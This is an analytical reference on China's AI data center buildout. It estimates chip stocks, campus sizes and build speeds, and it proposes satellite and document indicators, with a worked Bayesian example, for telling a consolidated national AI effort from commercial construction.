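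A project in Burqin County, northern Xinjiang, unveiled in October 2024, planned 1,000 servers with Chinese chips and only 100 with H100s or H200s. It dates from the same quarter as the approvals Bloomberg studied. Some buyers apparently wanted a small Nvidia cluster beside a much larger Chinese one. C4ADS also found that restricted Nvidia chips are often listed within large orders covering many products, which can conceal the purchases.

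Hualong's figures for the first Chongqing cluster at Yiwu work out at 16 chips per server, while the standard H100 server holds eight. This supports the official description of the cluster as Chinese-made. Yiwu also works with Huawei to train staff to run computing clusters, which suggests that the park has some Huawei equipment.

This evidence covers only part of the park. If the 340 P cited by Chongqing's regulator come from those 2,048 chips, they are less than 2 percent of Yiwu's total. Operators with smuggled chips would have reason to hide them, so the lack of local media reports about Nvidia proves little. But if H100s supplied all 21,500 P at 16-bit precision, Yiwu would need about 21,700 of them, nearly as many as the former US officials thought were in all of China. Yiwu more likely uses mostly Chinese chips, possibly with some Nvidia servers among the 19 companies there.

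Confirming that a site has H200s would no longer prove smuggling. The United States began allowing sales to approved Chinese customers in December 2025, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, and Alibaba is among those approved. By September 2026, some H200s had reached Chinese buyers, though The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* suggests the chips may be in Hong Kong. An analyst who finds an H200 in a Yiwu contract would need the delivery date and the buyer's name to judge whether the purchase was legal.

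## Telling a consolidated national effort from commercial construction

The largest AI campuses analysts have measured in western China are growing more slowly than the fastest private projects in the United States. A consolidated national effort, in which the state concentrates a large share of China's AI chips on one developer or training program, would have to stand out from ordinary commercial growth.

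### How fast companies normally build

Huawei's buildings at Horinger took about two years on average to build. Nearly three years after clearing the land, Huawei had three AI buildings running and hadn't started another, Building 3. By August 2025, VNET had started nine buildings at Ulanqab, but only one was running. A company that expands in phases can wait for chips or customers before it commits to the next building.

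Epoch AI's figure of roughly a year for each of VNET's eastern buildings looks too short. By its own dates, the estimated start of operation is 15 months after the first clearing for Building 1 and 19 months after it for Building 2. Those estimates allow three months for fit-out. For American campuses, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, which would add about two months at Ulanqab. An analyst comparing Chinese and American build times should use the same allowance for both, or the Chinese sites will look faster than they are.

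Ownership is also spread across many companies. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence in Inner Mongolia, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). That averages 10 billion yuan each, or about $1.5 billion, which would pay for roughly 39 MW per company, including chips, at Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt.

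Chinese sites are also far smaller than the largest American one. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, while Epoch AI's current figures imply 5.5 percent. The estimate for Horinger is the same in both cases:

81,000 ÷ 1,112,000 ≈ 7.3 percent

81,000 ÷ 1,475,000 ≈ 5.5 percent

The 7 percent matches Epoch AI's August 2026 entry for Colossus 2, and the lower figure uses Epoch AI's late November total. The increase between those two totals is more than four times Horinger's capacity. Because the Horinger estimate is uncertain, Horinger's share of the current total could be from 2 to 10 percent. VNET's Ulanqab campus comes to about 8 percent.

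The difference in speed is just as large.

| Site | Land clearing | First estimated operation | Later estimate | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Feb 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 16 months | 61 MW a month |
| VNET Ulanqab | Mar 2024 | 38 MW after 15 months | 221 MW after 20 months | 11 MW a month |
| Huawei Horinger | Oct 2023 | 42 MW after 20 months | 170 MW after 34 months | 5 MW a month |

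A Chinese campus that went from bare ground to several hundred megawatts in a year would be new for China, but a company with enough money and chips could build it without state direction. The private company that built Colossus 2 started beside an existing building and put gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. The first Colossus took a little over four months (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*). Other gigawatt campuses have taken longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives about two years for the expansion of the Stargate site in Abilene and four to five for Meta's Hyperion.

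### State money and gigawatt plans

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centers. The plan would connect scattered data centers into one grid by 2028, mostly under China Mobile and China Telecom, with local suppliers providing at least 80 percent of the core technology (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*).

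A larger official figure followed on July 31. The NDRC expects computing power networks to receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The two figures may cover different things, so they don't show that the budget doubled in seven weeks. NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi said computing development relies mainly on enterprise investment and would leave enormous room for private capital.

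Company budgets make that plausible. Four trillion yuan over five years is about $118 billion a year. According to Introl, Goldman Sachs projected that Chinese internet firms would invest more than $70 billion in data centers in 2026, so those firms could cover more than half of the annual average. The computing network is also one of six infrastructure programs meant partly to support economic growth. The NDRC expects more, about 5 trillion yuan, to go into underground pipes.

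State ownership is a poor indicator of a national AI effort because it is so common. State-owned telecom companies and banks run data centers for ordinary business. China Mobile's project in Yiwu, for example, is for customers in Chongqing. If analysts counted every state-owned data center as part of a national AI effort, they would find sites in nearly every province.

The national computing platform works as a marketplace, although its stated purpose sounds more like consolidation. Xinhua says the platform is meant to pool the nation's computing resources centrally and is connecting platforms in 31 provincial-level regions. It has more than 10,000 enterprise users, over 200 service providers and more than 2,000 computing products, so it spreads chips among many users instead of reserving them for one, as a consolidated effort would.

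The platform could still make a later consolidation easier. It has collected billions of monitoring records, so officials may be able to see where chips are idle. China has also built more than 70 "transmission corridors" for computing between hubs and other regions. If large amounts of capacity disappeared from the marketplace and sellers gave no commercial reason, that would be stronger evidence of consolidation than the platform's existence.

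Gigawatt plans are also weak evidence of a consolidated national effort. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists five American sites projected to reach between 1,531 and 2,263 MW of IT power by 2028, the largest being Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. In Ulanqab, companies have announced gigawatt projects that they may take a decade to finish or never fully build. Chip supply limits all of these Chinese plans, including any the state might direct.

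### How many chips China has

China had access to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to ChinaTalk, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese companies rented roughly 1.0 million of that abroad, which satellite images of western China can't show, and the rest was inside the country.

| Chips in China | H100e |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
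| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Total | About 1.8 million |

The smuggled total is the least certain, ranging from under 200,000 to more than 1.3 million. ChinaTalk counted 650,000 Huawei 910Cs, while the estimate Cottier and Bye use had reached 907,000 by the end of March 2026. The table therefore probably describes the situation around the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will add about 880,000 H100e in 2026. That assumes 1.5 million chips, half of them a version of the Ascend 950 that avoids the scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in most leading AI chips, which is Huawei's main bottleneck this year. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations uses a wider range of assumptions: 1 million chips in a median case and 2 million in an aggressive one, split equally between 910Cs and 950s. Those cases work out to about 630,000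 and 1.27 million H100e.

Adding Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 to ChinaTalk's count gives around 2.7 million H100e in China by the end of the year. This total is probably somewhat low because it leaves out imports and other Chinese makers' output in 2026.

Official figures offer a rough check. Xinhua reports 2,185 exaflops of AI computing nationwide in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. That equals 1.1 million H100e if officials count 8-bit operations, or 2.2 million if they count 16-bit ones. The higher figure is close to the midpoint between ChinaTalk's 1.8 million and the year-end total of 2.7 million. This match is consistent with evidence that officials in Inner Mongolia count at 16-bit precision, but ChinaTalk's estimate is too uncertain for it to establish which precision the national figure uses.

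By this count, VNET's Ulanqab campus has between 4 and 5 percent of the chips in China, and Huawei's Horinger campus has 3 percent.

### What a million H100e would take

A site with a million H100e would be smaller than Colossus 2 but eight times as large as VNET's campus. If it used 910Cs at Ulanqab's ratio of computing to power,

IT power = 1,000,000 ÷ 123,000 × 221 MW ≈ 1.8 GW

capital cost = 1,000,000 ÷ 123,000 × $8.4 billion ≈ $68 billion

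With a peak PUE of 1.4, the site would need about 2.5 GW from the grid, which a large 500-kilovolt substation could supply. It would need nearly 1,100 chillers of the size used at Colossus 2. Nobody could hide such a site from a satellite with 50-centimeter resolution, but an analyst would still have to know where to point the satellite.

Chip supply is a tighter limit than power. A million H100e would require about 1.3 million 910Cs. Huawei had sold 907,000 by the end of March, and Epoch AI expects it to make about 430,000 in all of 2026. Even if the March total included no 2026 chips, the site would need almost every 910C that Huawei has made or will make by the end of the year. VNET and Horinger seem to have about 266,000 910Cs already.

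Other chips would change the size of the site, as estimates for existing and planned buildings show.

| Chip | Basis for the ratio | IT power for 1 million H100e | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | VNET Ulanqab | 1.8 GW | $68 billion |
| Ascend 950 | Next building at Horinger | About 3.6 GW | About $140 billion |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | Colossus 2 | 0.85 GW | $32 billion |

The costs apply one standard rate per gigawatt to Chinese and American sites, and a Chinese builder might pay less.

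Berg and Ho describe a much larger national project in the United States. They define it as one that the government starts, that combines private computing resources, and that spends a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. They calculate that it could gather about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027. That is around ten times all the AI chips in China. They estimate that it would need 7.4 GW of power, partly by assuming that chips become 40 percent more efficient each year. At Ulanqab's current power per H100e, the same capacity would need almost 50 GW.

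Spending is less of an obstacle for China. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak, and NASA's budget was about 0.8 percent at the peak of Apollo. China's planned 4 trillion yuan of computing investment averages 800 billion a year, or nearly 0.6 percent of a GDP of around 140 trillion yuan. This investment could therefore reach the scale of a national project even if hundreds of companies spent the money separately.

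Berg and Ho estimate that pooling existing resources, without adding new chips, would multiply the computing available to the largest American project by four or five. If the same ratio held in China, with Ulanqab as the starting point, the pooled total would be roughly 500,000 to 600,000 H100e. A Chinese national effort could therefore be important at well below a million H100e.

### Five indicators and their thresholds

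No published study seems to have tested which features in satellite images distinguish a consolidated national effort from commercial construction. The thresholds below exceed what companies in China have built so far.

| Indicator | Proposed threshold (this reference's judgment) | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of China's chips | A quarter of the H100e in China at one site or linked group, for one developer | A large commercial customer gets most of a supplier's output |
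| Buildings started together | Shells for 1 GW of IT power begun within six months | A joint groundbreaking or a subsidy deadline |
| Cooling and substations | Equipment for 1.5 GW installed at one site, with known tenants needing less than half | A landlord builds ahead of demand |
| Time from clearing to operation | 500 MW running within 12 months | Prefabricated modules or a reused building |
| Stalled fit-out elsewhere | AI halls under three or more owners idle nine months after completion, while one site fills | A chip shortage or weak demand |

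Chip share comes closest to the definition of a consolidated effort, but it is the hardest to measure because analysts can identify the chips and the developer only from documents. A quarter of 2.7 million H100e is about 675,000 H100e, which would need 1.2 GW of IT power if it came from 910Cs.

Commercial concentration is already fairly close to a quarter. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data center capacity, spread over many sites. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of global AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The top labs may take a much larger share within a few years, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026). Because concentration could increase without government direction, the threshold may have to rise.

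Huawei and DeepSeek could produce such a concentration for commercial reasons. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, argue that Huawei supplies computing that DeepSeek needs and can't buy, while DeepSeek gives Huawei a leading developer to prove that its chips can train and run models. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027, partly because of pressure to build a fully Chinese system. A 1 GW DeepSeek campus filled with Ascend 950s, like the one reported for Ulanqab, would have about 270,000 H100e, or 10 percent of China's estimated stock at the end of 2026, which is well below the threshold.

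Imported chips could let Chinese companies build giant sites without concentrating the country's AI computing power. In one of McGuire's scenarios, Nvidia sells 3 million H200s to China in 2026, and Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance each get 750,000. Any of the four could then build a site of about 1.1 GW. But the imports would raise China's total to around 5.7 million H100 equivalents, so each company would hold only 13 percent of it. So far, H200 deliveries have been far smaller than the scenario assumes.

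A single site can also serve several developers. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, and Epoch AI warns that a data center isn't necessarily devoted to one training run. Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably serves a variety of users. A large training run doesn't need a national effort either. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by Meituan, a food delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If those were 910Cs, they would equal about 38,000 H100 equivalents.

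Buildings that start together are easy to count in free satellite images. VNET's four running buildings average 55 MW, so 1 GW would take about 18 similar ones. The six-month limit excludes ordinary phased construction, but it may not exclude unrelated projects, because local governments often hold one ceremony for several, as they did for four in Horinger New Area. An analyst should therefore check the owners' names first. The same building design and cooling layout on plots with different legal owners would be stronger evidence of a consolidated effort than a shared start date, though the owners might have hired the same contractor.

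The 1.5 GW threshold for cooling and substations is about twice the 700 MW that Epoch AI projects for VNET's campus in late 2027. The threshold counts only installed cooling, because substations are often built years before the demand arrives. The tenant condition matters because Microsoft or Meta could pass 1.5 GW with their own known needs. In China, landlords often keep tenants' names private, so an analyst may struggle to tell whether a site has no tenant or an undisclosed one.

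Build time deserves the least weight of the five indicators. Colossus 2 reached an estimated 490 MW a little over 13 months after land clearing, so a project that met the proposed threshold would be only slightly faster than what an American company has already built. Prefabricated data centers could also cut months from a Chinese project. Speed might show that someone gave a project priority, but that could be a private company or a planning agency.

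A stalled fit-out could be a sign that chips are going somewhere else. Three to five months is a normal allowance for fit-out, and Horinger's Building 2 may take about six, counting from the first image that showed it complete. It would therefore be unusual for a hall with dense cooling to sit idle for nine months. The nine-month threshold has no megawatt figure because Ulanqab alone already has about 650 MW of racks that aren't operating, many of which may be unsuitable for AI.

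Rents help explain why a data center is empty. When Chinese data centers stood empty in early 2025, the monthly rent for a server with H100s had fallen from 180,000 to 75,000 yuan, according to Introl. Falling rents suggest that customers don't want the capacity. The situation had reversed by September 2026, when *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had put off sales abroad. If rents are high and halls are still empty, chips are probably scarce. A shortage should slow most buyers, while a site to which chips were being diverted would fill on schedule. But a supplier short of chips may also serve its biggest customer first, so one site filling on schedule while others wait wouldn't prove that the state was involved.

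### A worked update

Analysts can use Bayes' rule to measure the combined strength of several weak indicators. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5 percent probability that a consolidated effort is under way, then makes three observations in 2027. All percentages in this example are assumed.

| Observation | Chance if consolidated | Chance if commercial | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling for 1.5 GW at one site | 50% | 10% | 5 |
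| 500 MW running there within a year | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Idle AI halls under three other owners | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |

A probability of 5 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 19. If the observations were independent, the analyst could multiply the odds by all three ratios:

1/19 × 5 × 2 × 2.5 ≈ 1.32

Odds of 1.32 to 1 are a probability of 57 percent. But the observations aren't independent. A company that could afford 1.5 GW would also be likely to build fast, and its purchases could leave other companies short of chips. Once the analyst knows about the giant site, the other two observations are less surprising under the commercial explanation. Reducing their ratios to 1.3 and 1.5 gives

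1/19 × 5 × 1.3 × 1.5 ≈ 0.51

That is a probability of 34 percent, enough to justify more research but not an announcement that China has started a national AI project.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the starting probability. With the reduced ratios, an analyst who began at 1 percent would end at 9 percent, and one who began at 20 percent would end at 71 percent, even if they agreed about every image.

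A document could change the estimate as much as another satellite observation. For example, a company filing might show an ordinary commercial lease for most of the site. If the chance of finding such a filing is 70 percent for a commercial project and 30 percent for a state effort that works through a company, finding one lowers the probability of a state effort from 34 to 18 percent. An order requiring Huawei to serve one developer before its other customers would raise that probability sharply.

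### Training without a new site

All of this assumes that a consolidated effort would involve new construction. The strongest objection is that the state could instead connect existing data centers or assign their chips to one developer.

Distance is less of a barrier to training one model across several sites than it seems. In the simplest method, each site keeps a full copy of the model and works on different data. After each step, the sites exchange the updates they have computed, and every copy applies the average. Even across 2,000 kilometers, the signal delay hardly matters if a step takes many seconds, but the amount of data the sites must exchange is a bigger problem.

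China's Future Network Test Facility, which opened in December 2025, connects 40 cities with 55,000 kilometers of optical fiber. Introl reports that Chinese media claim the network's pooled computers achieve 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. The project's director, Liu Yunjie, said that a training step for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes about 16 seconds on the network and over 20 seconds longer without it. That comparison shows an advantage over an ordinary network, but testing the 98 percent claim would require the same training run at a single site.

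The facility's own transfer test gives a sense of the difficulty. Liu's team sent 72 terabytes in just under 1.6 hours, or about 12.5 gigabytes per second. For a model with 300 billion parameters, the changes from one step fill 600 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter:

600 GB ÷ 12.5 GB per second = 48 seconds

That is three times the 16-second step, so two sites would need a connection at least three times as fast to exchange everything after each step. Modern optical fiber can carry far more. Developers can also compress the data or let each site take many steps between exchanges, though this may make training less efficient. Linking a few large campuses therefore looks feasible, whether or not the 98 percent claim is true.

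Existing sites would limit the size of a consolidated effort. In their search of Chinese AI data centers, Cottier and Bye found only two, VNET's Ulanqab campus and Huawei's Wuhu campus, that are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If Wuhu has around 100,000 H100e, the three sites together have about 300,000. That is only 11 percent of the chips in China and a fifth of Colossus 2, but it would be about eight times Meituan's reported cluster if that cluster used 910Cs. A developer could use all three sites without any change that a satellite would detect.

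Reaching a quarter of China's chips would take another 375,000 H100e, equivalent to three more campuses the size of Ulanqab. Much of this would have to come from smaller data centers with different chips, including Nvidia's H20s and several Chinese makes. Each extra site would need a fast connection, and a slow group of chips could delay the rest. The state might prefer to use the scattered chips to serve finished models and keep the best-connected campuses for training.

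Reassigning chips would also force the companies that lost them to delay models, raise prices or rent more capacity abroad. Some of these companies publish accounts or sell services to the public, so a large diversion would be hard to hide for long. Signs would include sudden contract cancellations, a drop in the capacity for sale on the national platform, and tenders for very fast connections between a few campuses. Satellite images would be of little help, except to show that a supposedly empty hall had started running.

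The objection weakens over several years, because most of China's future chips haven't been made yet. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is nearly half the total stock ChinaTalk counted inside the country. Those chips will need power and cooling wherever they are installed. At the ratios for the 910C and the 950, 880,000 H100e would need 1.6 to 3.2 GW of IT power. Idle racks in places like Ulanqab could hold some of the chips, but many ordinary halls lack the cooling for AI servers, and upgrading them would add new equipment on the roof or beside the walls.

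The absence of a giant site so far is only weak evidence against a national effort. Suppose the chance of seeing no such site is 60 percent if an effort exists, because it might be new or spread over linked campuses, and 98 percent if none exists. An analyst who initially put the probability of an effort at 5 percent would then lower it only to about 3 percent.
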